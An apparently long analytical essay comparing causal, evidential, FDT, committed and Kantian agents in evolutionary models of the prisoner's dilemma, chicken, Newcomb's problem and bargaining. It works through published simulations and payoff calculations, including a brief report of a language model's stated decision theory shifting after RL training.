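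Harris also found that players buy information only when the share of reciprocators is neither very low nor very high. Within that range, when reciprocators are less common, they defect against strangers and buy information to find each other. When they are more common, they cooperate with strangers and buy information to avoid materialists. These results concern preferences, and both types choose their acts in the ordinary causal way.

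*Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (McNamara, Stephens and colleagues, 2008) developed the model of trustworthy and untrustworthy partners mentioned earlier, which doesn't assume that anyone reasons. One player decides whether to trust another. If she doesn't, both get s. If she does, the other player can cooperate, which gives both of them r, or defect, which gives him 1 and her nothing. The payoffs are ordered s < r < 1. Each individual inherits a probability of cooperating when trusted and a rule for deciding whom to trust. Some trust everyone, some trust no one, and others give up c of their payoff to see n of the partner's past decisions and trust him if he cooperated often enough.

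One of their examples uses s = 0.56, r = 0.77 and c = 0.04. If we assume for simplicity that each partner always cooperates or always defects, then with these values looking is better than trusting everyone when more than 7% of partners defect, and better than trusting no one when more than 19% cooperate. Looking is therefore the best of the three options when between 19% and 93% of partners cooperate.

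McNamara and colleagues found that without observation, complete untrustworthiness was always the most common trait. With one observation per partner, observing was worthwhile only when frequent mutations kept partners varied. With two or more observations, the observers could maintain that variation themselves. Partners who never cooperate do best with individuals who trust everyone, while partners who cooperate often enough to be trusted but still defect now and then do best with observers. Both kinds of partner can do equally well overall, so both persist, and the difference between them keeps observing worthwhile. For some parameter values, the mix of types kept cycling rather than settling.

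### Animals that respond and animals that don't

Animals that eavesdrop on fights also get their information from other animals' past behaviour. Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, extended Johnstone's model of eavesdropping to animals that tend to meet relatives. Their eavesdroppers play dove against an opponent that won its last contest and hawk against one that lost. The population is infinite, and no pair meets twice. When animals meet at random, the model is the same as Johnstone's, and all three types coexist. With resource value V and injury cost C, the share of eavesdroppers is

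8V(C − V) / (C² + 8CV)

With the bridge payoffs (V = 4, C = 8), the population settles at 40% eavesdroppers, 50% hawks and 10% doves. All three types earn 0.25, compared with 1 for hawks and doves when there are no eavesdroppers. Both animals play hawk in 44% of contests, up from 25%. Eavesdroppers avoid some fights, but they also make winning more valuable, because a winner can expect the next eavesdropper to back down.

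Even an eavesdropper that sees the last contest correctly gets imperfect information. In this mix, hawks won their last contest 69% of the time and doves 6%. An eavesdropper will sometimes fight a hawk that lost its last contest, much as a causal agent at the bridge sometimes misses a commitment.

Baker and colleagues found that relatedness changes these shares. When the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from injury, eavesdropping is most common at intermediate levels of relatedness. At high levels, doves take over completely, because an animal that injures its opponent is then usually harming one of its own kind.

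Eavesdropping can produce a combination of hawks, doves and responsive animals, and the Groningen simulations also produced a mix of responsive and consistent animals. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* reports the same result for any two-player game with two pure strategies. Frequency dependence alone doesn't explain why the same individuals are responsive each time, since they could all switch between responding and not responding. The review describes another model in which responding becomes easier with experience, so animals that happen to start responding keep doing it, and stable differences develop between individuals.

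Responsive and unresponsive animals can also coexist when nobody is watching anybody. Cavailles, Kuzmics and Grube (2025), in *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli*, modelled animals choosing between two feeding sites. Site A always has the same amount of food, which counts as 1 unit per animal in the whole population. Site B has λ units per animal in bad times and η in good times. Animals at the same site share its food equally. Each animal can always go to A, always go to B, or pay a small cost to learn the state of B and go there only in good times. (It could also do the reverse, but no animal does so in equilibrium.)

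In a very large population where information costs almost nothing, the stable shares are:

- always A: 1/(1 + η)
- always B: λ/(1 + λ)
- responsive: (η − λ)/((1 + η)(1 + λ))

If λ is 0.5 and η is 2, each type makes up a third of the population. In bad times, two thirds of the animals are at A and one third at B, and every animal gets 1.5 units. In good times the proportions reverse and every animal gets 3. The responsive animals even out the amount of food per animal between the two sites, so they get no more than the animals that never look. How often good times occur doesn't affect each type's share of the population unless getting information noticeably reduces an animal's payoff.

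Cavailles and colleagues also explain why an individual might stick to one strategy. If animals differ even slightly in what suits them, for instance because one nests closer to A, almost every animal strictly prefers one of the three strategies, while the share of the population using each strategy barely changes. These differences could be too small for a biologist to measure, which would fit the weak link that earlier studies found between animals' physical state and their personalities.

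These animals respond to the food supply and not to each other's dispositions, so none of them is committed in the sense that matters at the bridge. The model's counterpart to imperfect recognition is misreading the food supply. If each animal independently misreads the state of site B with probability ε, and ε is not too large, the responsive share is its original value divided by 1 − 2ε. An error rate of 10% raises it from 33% to 42%, because some responsive animals now go to the wrong site and it takes more of them to even out the food. Less reliable recognition also leaves a larger share of responsive agents at the bridge, but that is because an unnoticed commitment doesn't make anyone yield.

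## Do evidential agents do better as they become more common?

An evidential agent treats its choice as evidence about agents like itself, so what it chooses depends on how many of them there are. In the prisoner's dilemma, this can lead it to cooperate where a causal agent never would. Topper's version of the game, as before, pays 7 each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection, and 10 and 1 when only one player defects. Cooperating therefore always costs an agent 3, and the other player's cooperation is always worth 6 to it. An agent's average payoff is therefore

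4 + 6 × (chance that the other cooperates) − 3 × (chance that it cooperates itself)

### Evidential agents who cannot recognise each other

Suppose a share e of the population is evidential, the rest is causal, and nobody can tell which type an opponent is. The causal agents all defect. An evidential agent expects every other evidential agent to choose as it does, because they face the same problem and reason in the same way. If it cooperates, it expects its opponent to cooperate with probability e, which gives an expected payoff of 1 + 6e. If it defects, it expects its opponent to defect too, which gives a payoff of 4. It therefore judges cooperation to be better when e is above one half.

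That calculation is correct but incomplete. In a population that is 80% evidential, evidential agents average 5.8 by cooperating, and they would average 4 if they all defected. But causal agents average 8.8. Since nobody can tell the types apart, causal agents receive as much cooperation as evidential ones, and they keep the 3 that each cooperator gives up. Their average is 3 higher than that of evidential agents whenever more than half the population is evidential.

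The evidential share therefore falls until it reaches one half. Just above that point, evidential agents earn 4 and causal agents earn 7. Just below it, the evidential agents defect too. They still earn 4, but the causal agents' earnings drop from 7 to 4. Selection then stops because the two types act alike. Any evidential share up to one half can persist, and the share may drift within that range. If it drifts above one half by chance, the evidential agents start cooperating again and selection brings their share back down.

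Evidential agents earn more as they become more common, from 4 when they are half the population to 7 when they are all of it. This doesn't help them spread, because the causal agents' earnings rise at the same rate.

It is optimistic to assume that evidential agents always make the same choice. If an evidential agent expects others of its type to match its choice 90% of the time, it cooperates only when evidential agents make up more than 62.5% of the population. If it expects them to match 75% of the time or less, it never cooperates.

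### What recognition adds

Topper simulated 10,000 agents of three types: FDT agents, defectors representing causal agents, and agents who always cooperate. Agents received a signal about each opponent's type, which was right 90% of the time and named each of the two wrong types 5% of the time. An FDT agent used Bayes's rule to estimate from the signal the probability that its opponent was another FDT agent. It then reasoned that another FDT agent would choose as it did.

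In the first generation, FDT agents averaged 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. The same figures come out by hand if each type starts with a third of the population and FDT agents cooperate only when the signal says "FDT":

| | Meets FDT | Meets a defector | Meets a cooperator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FDT** | 6.7 | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.8 |
| **Defector** | 4.3 | 4 | 10 | 6.1 |
| **Cooperator** | 1.3 | 1 | 7 | 3.1 |

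FDT agents get almost half of their early income from the cooperators, whom they exploit almost as thoroughly as the defectors do. A cooperator will cooperate whatever an FDT agent does, so the FDT agent has no reason to cooperate in return. FDT agents out-earn the defectors only because of their meetings with other FDT agents. An FDT agent earns 2.4 more in those meetings than a defector would, but 0.15 less against everyone else, because it sometimes misreads the signal and cooperates by mistake.

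A lead that comes from meeting one's own type needs enough of that type to meet. Let f be the share of FDT agents. Other FDT agents cooperate with an FDT agent 90% of the time and with a defector 5% of the time, so an FDT agent receives cooperation more often than a defector by 0.85f. It also gives cooperation in 0.9f + 0.05(1 − f) of its meetings, or 0.05 + 0.85f, while a defector gives none. The FDT agent comes out ahead when

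6 × 0.85f > 3 × (0.05 + 0.85f)

which holds when f is above 5.9%. The number of unconditional cooperators makes no difference to this threshold, because they treat both types the same.

Weaker signals raise the threshold quickly. The table assumes, as Topper does, that errors fall equally on the two wrong types.

| Accuracy of the signal | FDT share needed to out-earn defectors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
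| 80% | 14% |
| 70% | 27% |
| 65% | 37% |
| 60% | 50% |

At 50% accuracy, no share is enough.

These thresholds fit what Topper found when he varied the signal's accuracy. FDT agents did not win at 60% accuracy, but they did at about 65%. At 60%, they need half the population to pull ahead. If they start with a third, they never reach half, because the defectors grow slightly faster as the cooperators die out. At 65%, they need only 37%, and the disappearance of the cooperators raises their share from a third to above that level.

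Topper also started with nine defectors for every FDT agent. With signals that are 90% accurate, a 10% share should have been enough, but the FDT agents didn't take over unless he allowed mutation, and cooperation began only when the two types were nearly equal in number.

Slow selection could account for part of this. At a share of 10%, FDT agents earn 4.14 and defectors 4.03, and each generation replaces only 1% of the population. If an agent's chance of being copied is proportional to its earnings, and its chance of removal is inversely proportional to them, the FDT share would still be below 20% after 750 generations. But an FDT agent should choose to cooperate at 10% whether or not its type is spreading, so the late start of cooperation remains unexplained. Perhaps the agents in that run got little use from their signals, since agents without signals start cooperating at a share of one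 half. If nobody was cooperating, all agents were earning 4, and mutation alone would have moved the shares slowly towards equality.

### Evidential agents in place of FDT agents

Topper left evidential agents out of the simulation, citing the theory's problems and its unpopularity, but it is fairly clear that they would have done as well as the FDT agents. Evidential decision theory and FDT disagree about the smoking gene, but in Topper's prisoner's dilemma the only link between two agents' acts is that they run the same procedure. An FDT agent treats its twin's cooperation as a result of the output it is choosing, and an evidential agent treats it as made likely by its own cooperation, but both give it the same probability.

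Evidential and FDT agents can still differ slightly in when they start cooperating. Suppose an evidential agent receives a signal that its opponent is evidential. The opponent will cooperate only if that signal is right and the opponent has read the agent's type correctly. Cooperating is worthwhile if the chance of both is above one half, which requires an evidential share of 6.5%. An FDT agent that chooses one rule for all its encounters also counts those in which it misreads a twin and defects while the twin cooperates. This lowers its threshold to 5.3%.

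The higher threshold protects evidential agents. Cooperating on the signal loses to defecting below 5.9%, and they don't start until 6.5%. Below that, they defect and earn 4 like everyone else, so selection doesn't remove them. Above it, their lead over causal agents grows with their share:

| Evidential share | Evidential agents earn | Causal agents earn |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.14 | 4.03 |
| 50% | 5.28 | 4.15 |
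| 90% | 6.42 | 4.27 |

With recognition, evidential agents do better in the sense that matters for selection as they become more common. They take over once their share of the population passes the threshold.

This depends on each agent's signal matching its actual type. When nearly everyone is an FDT agent, a defector that sent the FDT signal would average 9.4, while the FDT agents would average 6.7. Such defectors would spread for the same reason that drivers with a spare steering wheel did at the bridge. Topper's simulation doesn't include this type. It also doesn't include chicken, so it doesn't show how FDT or evidential agents would fare against committed ones.

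### Meeting one's own kind

Cooperation can also benefit cooperators without any signals if agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance, as relatives who live close together do. In 1994, the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that a type's average fitness then has a form that decision theorists already knew.

With random pairing, the fitness of strategy B is

Σ pr(A) × π(B | A)

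where the sum runs over all the strategies A in the population, pr(A) is the share of A, and π(B | A) is what B earns against A. This resembles expected utility as Leonard Savage defined it, where the probabilities of the possible states are the same for every act. When pairing isn't random, the fitness of B is

Σ pr(A given B) × π(B | A)

Here each payoff is weighted by how often a B-player meets an A-player, which may differ from how often other players meet one. Richard Jeffrey used the same form in *The Logic of Decision*, where the weights are the probabilities of the states given the act. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by the resulting weighted sum.

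In Skyrms's example, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.9 and mutual defection gives each 0.6. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. If both types meet their own kind 90% of the time, cooperators average 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.81, and defectors average 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.64. With random pairing, defectors would average more than cooperators, whatever the share of each type in the population.

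The cooperators in Skyrms's model don't reason at all. The conditional probabilities in the fitness formula describe how often the types meet, and no agent needs to know them or act on them. The model therefore doesn't show that selection favours evidential reasoners whenever agents tend to meet their own kind.

The same is true with Topper's payoffs. If agents meet their own type 90% of the time, unconditional cooperators average 6.4 and defectors 4.6. Evidential agents in the cooperators' place would also cooperate and earn 6.4. They would do better than causal agents, but only by as much as unconditional cooperators do. If the same evidential agents are instead paired at random in a population split equally between evidential and causal agents, they average 4 by cooperating and the causal agents average 7. The agents reason the same way in both populations, so which type does better depends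 on how they are paired.

The two formulas also show where the evidential agents went wrong when they couldn't recognise each other. With Topper's payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile to an evidential agent if it raises the probability of the other's cooperation by more than one half. Selection favours cooperators if their probability of receiving cooperation exceeds defectors' by more than one half. Without recognition, an evidential agent's cooperation raised the probability of the other's cooperation from 0 to e, a large increase, but causal agents received cooperation exactly as often as evidential ones, so the difference that matters for selection was zero. An evidential agent can use its own calculation to predict selection only if its type receives cooperation and the others don't, whether through pairing or through signals.

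### Newcomb's problem has no mix

Topper also tested his agents on a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. Each agent faces a predictor instead of being paired with another agent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if she expects the agent, after seeing it, to leave the $1,000 in the other.

An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 and takes only the other box, because the predictor is predicting the output of its decision procedure. If the predictor is accurate, that box contains $1 million. A causal agent takes both boxes, but the other box is empty, so it gets $1,000. These payoffs are the same however common FDT agents are, so FDT agents take over from any starting share, much as defectors do in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

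Topper's omission of evidential agents matters here because they would have died out with the causal agents in this simulation, whereas they could have replaced the FDT agents in the prisoner's dilemma simulation. Someone who can already see the million learns nothing more about it from her own choice, so an evidential agent takes both boxes, as a causal agent does. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, notes that both tend to end up poor in this version.

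Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. Each prisoner's choice is a sign of what the other does but doesn't cause it, just as taking one box is a sign that the million is there. Newcomb's predictor is outside the population and treats every agent by the same rule, but in the prisoner's dilemma another member of the population takes the predictor's place. Only some members reward cooperation, and selection changes how many of them there are.

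### Does success show which theory is rational?

Topper holds that doing well in such populations settles which decision theory is rational. Philosophers debated a similar claim long before anyone simulated these populations. *Riches and Rationality* opens with a dialogue about Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 90% of the time. With the usual amounts of money, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000. Chloe tells Erica, who took one box, that she would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both, whatever the prediction was. Erica agrees but still thinks she chose well, and asks why Chloe isn't rich.

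The best-known causalist answer is Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), which argues that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. By the time they chose, the money was either there or not, and "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Lewis took the point from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who argued that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and pays well for predicted irrationality, irrational people will be well paid, but this doesn't show that the rational ones were wrong.

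The same reply applies to Topper's prisoner's dilemma. An FDT agent gets 3 less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever its opponent does. FDT agents come out ahead because the signal leads other FDT agents to treat them better. A causal theorist can say that the population rewards agents for being FDT agents, and that each of them would do even better by defecting this once.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists describe Newcomb's problem as an unusual case that rewards irrationality. Topper's case is harder to dismiss that way, because the prisoner's dilemma has no eccentric benefactor and the agents who reward cooperation also profit from it. Causal theorists can still distinguish a rational disposition from a rational act. On that view, defecting is the rational act for an agent whose signal has already gone out, even if it was wise to become an agent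 with that signal.

Lewis didn't think the reply should convince his opponents. He asked whether a predictor could put evidential agents at the same disadvantage by announcing that she would leave a million for anyone who made the choice that evidential decision theory calls irrational, whichever that was. He showed that no such problem is possible, because every assumption about which choice is irrational leads to a contradiction. If taking one box is irrational, then taking one box is a sign that the million is there, which makes it the better choice by evidential standards. The same happens if taking both is irrational. If the two choices are equally good, the predictor never leaves a million, and taking both is then better by $1,000.

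So an evidential theorist can consistently deny that a predictor could knowingly make the rational poor. In Lewis's words, "it's a standoff". *Richness and rationality* also concludes that the argument from riches doesn't resolve the dispute.

 

Lewis's proof assumes that the agent can't see into the box. In the transparent version, an evidential agent can see what is there, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents. It takes both boxes, the predictor foresees this, and the agent ends up with $1,000. Evidential theorists who cite causal agents' low winnings as an argument against causal theory then have to explain why their own agents do badly here, and the obvious explanation is the one Lewis gave for causal agents.

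Greene draws a different lesson, and his is the best case for Topper's side. He proposes testing decision theories as pharmacologists test medicines, by varying one thing and observing the effect, but in thought experiments. The result depends on what the experimenter varies. If she varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, taking the thousand always leaves the agent $1,000 richer. If she varies the agent's decision theory, as Topper's simulation does, theories that recommend leaving the thousand tend to bring in the million. Both experiments measure causes and effects, so on this view the two sides disagree about what to test, and someone who thinks in causal terms can still side with the one-boxers.

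Greene also requires a theory's success to generalise, so he thinks riches in the closed-box problem don't vindicate evidential decision theory. This requirement is hard to meet in populations. In an example Greene takes from Thomas Schelling, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. Choosing at random wins half the time, but people do much better because a large majority say heads. Schelling concluded that the best rule to be found is rational, whatever its justification. But saying heads is a good rule only because most other people say it, and it would be a bad rule among people who mostly said tails.

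The same is true of the theories in Topper's prisoner's dilemma. Under a test that Greene quotes from David Gauthier, a disposition is rational if an agent can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other. In a population that is 90% evidential, with no recognition, an agent that switches from evidential to causal reasoning raises its payoff from 6.4 to 9.4, so causal reasoning passes the test and evidential reasoning fails. With Topper's signals and the same shares, the same switch lowers its payoff from 6.42 to 4.27, so evidential reasoning passes and causal reasoning fails. Anyone who judges the theories by success must therefore specify the population, and also whether they mean the success of an individual agent or of the whole population. Without recognition, each agent does better by being causal, but agents earn 4 each in an all-causal population and 7 each in an all-evidential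 one.

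## What changes when committed, causal and evidential agents are all present?

In the prisoner's dilemma, evidential agents could take over a population only if they recognised each other. At the bridge they also face committed agents, who gain when others yield. If every driver can see who has committed, the payoffs among committed and causal agents are unchanged, and evidential agents yield to committed ones just as causal agents do.

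Two evidential agents expect each other to choose alike. If both insist with probability p, each averages 2 − 4p², which is highest when p is zero, so they both yield and get 2. Sasidevan and Sinha found that players who reason this way always yield in chicken exactly when twice the payoff for mutual yielding is at least the combined payoff of an insister and a yielder who meet. At the bridge both amounts are 4, so the condition only just holds. If insisting against a yielder were worth 6, two such players would do better if each insisted one time in six.

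That leaves meetings between causal and evidential agents, for which the table gives two possibilities:

| | Meets committed | Meets causal | Meets evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Committed** | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| **Causal** | 0 | 1 | 1 or 4 |
| **Evidential** | 0 | 1 or 0 | 2 |

The first number in each split cell is for *discerning* evidential agents, who know that their choice is no evidence about what a causal opponent will do and play against it as another causal agent would. The second is for *trusting* evidential agents, who assume a causal opponent is like them and yield. The causal agent foresees that they will yield, so it insists.

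### Discerning evidential agents

In a mix of 60% committed and 40% causal agents, everyone earns 0.4. The first evidential agent to join gets 0 from the committed agents and 1 from the causal ones, so it also earns 0.4. It has no advantage yet because it has no other evidential agents to meet.

Once there are several evidential agents, they start to earn more than the other two types. If they replace a quarter of the causal agents, the population is 60% committed, 30% causal and 10% evidential. Evidential agents then earn 0.5, while the other two types still earn 0.4. Evidential agents always out-earn causal ones by an amount equal to their own share of the population, so they spread slowly at first and then faster until the causal agents are gone.

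The committed agents become less common but survive. With 60% committed and 40% evidential agents, the evidential agents earn 0.8 and the committed ones 0.4, so the committed share falls. These two types get the same payoffs as unconditional insisters and yielders, so they also settle at half each, with every agent earning 1. A causal agent returning to this even mix would earn only 0.5.

Clashes fall from 40% of meetings to 25%. All the remaining agents are better off, including the committed ones, who earn more because they face fewer committed opponents.

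### Trusting evidential agents

A trusting evidential agent cannot enter the same starting mix. It yields to everyone there and earns 0, while the others earn 0.4.

Causal agents, however, can easily invade a population of committed and trusting evidential agents. That population also settles at half of each type, with everyone earning 1. The first causal agent gets 0 from the committed half and 4 from the evidential half, so it averages 2.

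Causal agents spread at first because they earn twice as much as everyone else. When they make up a quarter of the population and committed agents make up half, causal agents earn 1.25 and evidential agents earn 0.5. When causal agents reach 40% and evidential agents fall to 10%, causal agents earn only 0.8, because most of the uncommitted agents they meet are now causal too. Committed agents then earn 1, so their share grows. The evidential agents die out, and the population returns to 60% committed and 40% causal. Everyone now earns 0.4, less than half of what residents earned before causal agents spread.

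Under the replicator equation, the invading causal agents also double their share from 1% to 2% about 70 times as fast as discerning evidential agents do. In a small population, a few discerning evidential agents could therefore disappear by chance before they had any noticeable advantage.

Trusting agents apply evidential decision theory correctly, but they falsely believe that a causal opponent will match their choice, when it does the opposite. An evidential agent that knew this would insist, as it does against any opponent that predicts it accurately, and the causal agent would yield.

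Such evidential agents get the same payoffs as a driver with a spare steering wheel, so they spread even when they are rare, and they displace the causal agents.

### Mistaking some causal agents for evidential ones

Real agents would probably fall between the discerning and trusting types. Suppose evidential agents always recognise each other but mistake a causal agent for one of their own with probability e, and causal agents can tell when this has happened. When the two types meet, the evidential agent gets 1 − e on average and the causal agent gets 1 + 3e. Evidential agents then do better than causal ones only if they make up more than e/(1 − 2e) of the uncommitted population.

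| Causal agents mistaken for evidential | Evidential share of uncommitted agents needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | any |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 75% |
| one third or more | no share is enough |

The population therefore has two stable states at any error rate between zero and one third. If evidential agents start above the threshold, they displace the causal agents and the committed share settles at 50%. If they start below it, they die out and the committed share settles at 60%.

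### Removing the committed agents

As with the convention among causal agents, the committed share is lower when uncommitted agents do better with one another. How causal and evidential agents treat each other affects this share because it determines which of them survives.

Committed agents have no such effect on the contest between causal and evidential agents in any of the cases so far. Both types treat them the same way and earn 0 against them. Committed agents do slow the contest, because they leave fewer meetings in which the other two types fare differently. Removing them doesn't change which type wins, but it raises the winners' earnings. Discerning evidential agents would earn 2 instead of 1, and causal agents that had displaced trusting evidential agents would earn 1 instead of 0.4.

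Committed agents can change which type wins if being evidential carries a payoff penalty. Suppose discerning evidential agents recognise each other by a badge, and maintaining it reduces their payoff by 0.5 in every meeting. Without committed agents, evidential agents earn 1.5 in an all-evidential population and a causal newcomer earns 1, so causal agents cannot spread. Evidential agents keep their advantage as long as they make up more than half the population.

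If a few committed agents then enter the population, they earn almost 4 at first and spread until they make up 62.5% of it. At that point, committed and evidential agents both earn 0.25. Most of an evidential agent's meetings are now with committed agents, against whom its badge gives it no advantage. A causal newcomer earns 0.375, so causal agents spread and the evidential agents die out. The population ends up 60% committed and 40% causal.

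Removing the committed agents later does not bring the evidential agents back, because the remaining causal agents earn 1 each, while an evidential newcomer would earn 0.5 after paying for its badge.

### Kantian and Nash optimisers

No published model appears to put causal, evidential and committed agents together in a game of chicken. The closest work is by economists studying John Roemer's idea of Kantian optimisation. A Nash optimiser, like a causal agent, asks whether it would gain by changing its own act while everyone else's stayed the same. A Kantian optimiser asks whether it would gain if everyone scaled their acts up or down by the same factor. An evidential agent that expects others to choose as it does reasons similarly, but the Kantian applies this test as a rule and need not believe that others will do the same.

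Curry and Roemer (2012), in *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization*, put Kantian and Nash optimisers into one population and asked which would drive the other to extinction. In their prisoner's dilemma, two Kantians always cooperate under the same condition that Sasidevan and Sinha gave for always yielding in chicken. When players can see each other's type, a Kantian that meets a Nash optimiser plays as a Nash optimiser would, much like a discerning evidential agent. Kantians take over because they benefit from cooperating with each other and lose nothing to Nash optimisers.

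Curry and Roemer found the same in a game where chance picks one of two players to divide a sum. Nash optimisers keep the whole sum, as do Kantians paired with them, but a Kantian paired with another Kantian keeps only half. These players prefer a sure half to an even chance of everything. If utility is the square root of the amount received, then for a sum of 1, two Kantians get a utility of 0.71 each, and players in every other pair average 0.5 each.

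When players can't see each other's types, Nash optimisers win both games, except that in the prisoner's dilemma Kantians may also defect and become indistinguishable from Nash optimisers. This agrees with the earlier result for evidential agents who can't recognise each other.

Sloev and Lianos (2026) showed in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* that a Kantian can avoid exploitation without switching to Nash reasoning. In their model, two players contribute to something that benefits both. Suppose each unit contributed adds 1 to each player's payoff, and contributing x units subtracts x²/2 from the contributor's payoff. Two Nash optimisers contribute 1 unit each and get 1.5, while two Kantians contribute 2 units each and get 2.

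When a Kantian meets a Nash optimiser, the result depends on what the Kantian imagines both players scaling. If it imagines both scaling their whole contributions, it contributes 1.62 units and gets a payoff of 1.31, while the Nash optimiser still contributes 1 unit and gets 2.12. With these payoffs, Nash optimisers take over.

If the Kantian scales only the part of each contribution above the Nash level, the Nash optimiser's part stays zero whatever the factor. The Kantian can then adjust only its own contribution, so its best choice is the Nash level, and both players get 1.5. Under this rule, Kantians are evolutionarily stable, and their lead over Nash optimisers grows in proportion to their share of the population, as it does for discerning evidential agents at the bridge. A Kantian that scales whole contributions makes much the same mistake as a trusting evidential agent, because it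 acts as though the other player's choice would change with its own.

Laslier (2020), in *Do Kantians drive others to extinction*, found with an explicit model of evolution that Kantians do not always drive Nash optimisers to extinction in pure coordination games, contrary to Roemer's claim. This can happen when Kantians are too rare. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If Kantians always choose A, Nash optimisers have settled on B, and nobody can tell which type they are facing, Kantians do better only when they make up more than a third of the population.

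Curry and Roemer accept that visible types are not a lasting solution in the prisoner's dilemma, because a mutant would eventually copy the Kantians' signal and still play as a Nash optimiser. The even mix of committed and discerning evidential agents at the bridge has the same weakness, because a causal agent could pass for an evidential one.

Results of this kind depend on which types the modeller allows. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* criticises existing models of how preferences evolve for artificially restricting the available strategies. The chicken model here has the same limitation, because each evidential agent has to treat all causal agents in one prescribed way.

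### Models that compare decision theories directly

A few studies come close to comparing named decision theories. *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) models a population of agents and a population of predictors, who observe an agent's type to predict its choice. Agents that take their own predictability into account when calculating expected utility take one box, while those that ignore it take both. The two types correspond fairly well to evidential and causal agents facing a closed box, but they meet only predictors, never each other.

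*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* covers competition between answers from a single language model. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt and graded each one by the average payoff of its choice against the other 15. Some answers reasoned causally and defected, while others reasoned evidentially and cooperated. In an evenly split group, cooperating answers average −0.07 and defecting answers average 1.07, so training makes defection more likely.

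According to the prompts, the model was playing an exact copy of itself, but its grades came from a mixed group of answers. The grading therefore worked like random pairing in a population where cooperators cannot recognize each other. After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct.

Neither study includes committed agents or the game of chicken. Topper did run three types together (FDT agents, causal agents and agents that guessed at random) in a game where players try to guess two thirds of the average of all guesses. The population settled at about 78% FDT agents and 22% causal agents.

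The FDT agents out-earned the causal agents only because of the random guessers, who play no better than chance and almost disappear from the population, but whom mutation kept supplying. Without them, the FDT and causal agents would all guess zero and earn the same. The committed agents had a less extreme effect at the bridge, where removing them usually changed only how much the winners earned.

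The first-round guesses suggest why causal agents did worse. Causal agents guessed 23.68 and FDT agents guessed 21.05. Both figures follow if each type starts as a third of the population, random guesses average 50, and causal agents leave out their own type when they estimate the average. FDT agents include everyone, so they guess exactly two thirds of the average, while causal agents guess 12.5% too high.

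This error shrinks as causal agents become rarer, because they then leave out less of the population. It also matters less as the random guessers disappear. With 77% FDT agents, 22% causal agents and 1% random guessers, the guesses would be about 1.02 and 1.10. Selection between the two theories is very weak at that point, so a small rate of mutation could stop the FDT agents from taking over completely. If so, the 78% and 22% are a balance between selection and mutation, rather than a mix like the one at the bridge, where each theory does better when it is rare.

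Topper criticises his own model of causal agents, and the guessing game gives a good reason to do so. Under causal decision theory, an agent treats its choice as having no effect on what other causal agents guess, but it doesn't have to ignore their guesses. A causal agent that forecast everyone's guesses correctly would guess 20 in the first round, and so would an FDT agent facing such opponents. The two kinds of agent would then earn the same with or without the random guessers.

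## Can commitment to a fair share keep out commitment to a greedy one?

Two agents dividing a sum of money can commit to demanding any share, including exactly half, whereas a driver at the bridge could commit only to taking everything. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) examines which of these commitments survive selection when some agents stick to their demands and others adapt.

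Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, set out a close variant of the model. Two agents bargain over a sum of 1, and each names a demand. If the demands add up to more than 1, neither agent gets anything. **Obstinate** agents make the same demand of everyone. **Responsive** agents recognise the opponent's strategy and take whatever an obstinate demand leaves over. Two responsive agents split the sum equally. (In the examples below, agents whose demands leave something over share the remainder equally.)

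Against an obstinate opponent, a responsive agent accepts the remainder, as a causal agent would, because the opponent's demand is fixed and the remainder is the most it can get. Causal reasoning doesn't explain why two responsive agents split equally, because any division is an equilibrium between them. An evidential agent that expected its opponent to make the same demand would demand half. So Ellingsen's responsive agents behave most like the discerning evidential agents at the bridge, although the model is about strategies, not decision theories.

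### Why more than half must be fair

Suppose a fraction f of the population always demands half, and everyone else is responsive. Every bargain ends in an equal split, so everyone earns 0.5.

An obstinate newcomer who demands more than half gets nothing from the fair agents and its full demand d from the responsive ones. If f is the fraction of agents who are fair, the newcomer earns (1 − f) × d on average. It earns the most by demanding everything, which gives it 1 − f. That is less than 0.5 when f is above 0.5.

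Smaller greedy demands are easier to keep out. A newcomer who demands d fails if f is above 1 − 1/(2d), the threshold shown in the second column of this table. The last two columns show what happens without fair agents, when greedy agents who all demand d mix with responsive ones.

| Greedy demand | Fair share needed to keep it out | Greedy share with no fair agents | Everyone then earns |
|---|---|---|---|
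| 0.6 | 17% | 20% | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 33% | 50% | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 80% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0 |

A greedier agent can always enter the mixes in the last two columns. For example, when half the population demands 0.75 and half is responsive, a newcomer who demands everything earns 0.5 from the start, while the residents earn 0.375.

Fair agents can't enter that mix of greedy and responsive agents. They do as well as responsive agents against a responsive opponent, but they get nothing from a greedy one, while a responsive agent accepts 0.25. Their refusal also hurts the greedy agents, but responsive agents benefit from that without refusing anything. Fair agents can therefore keep greedy ones out of a population where fair commitment is already established, but they can't spread when they are rare.

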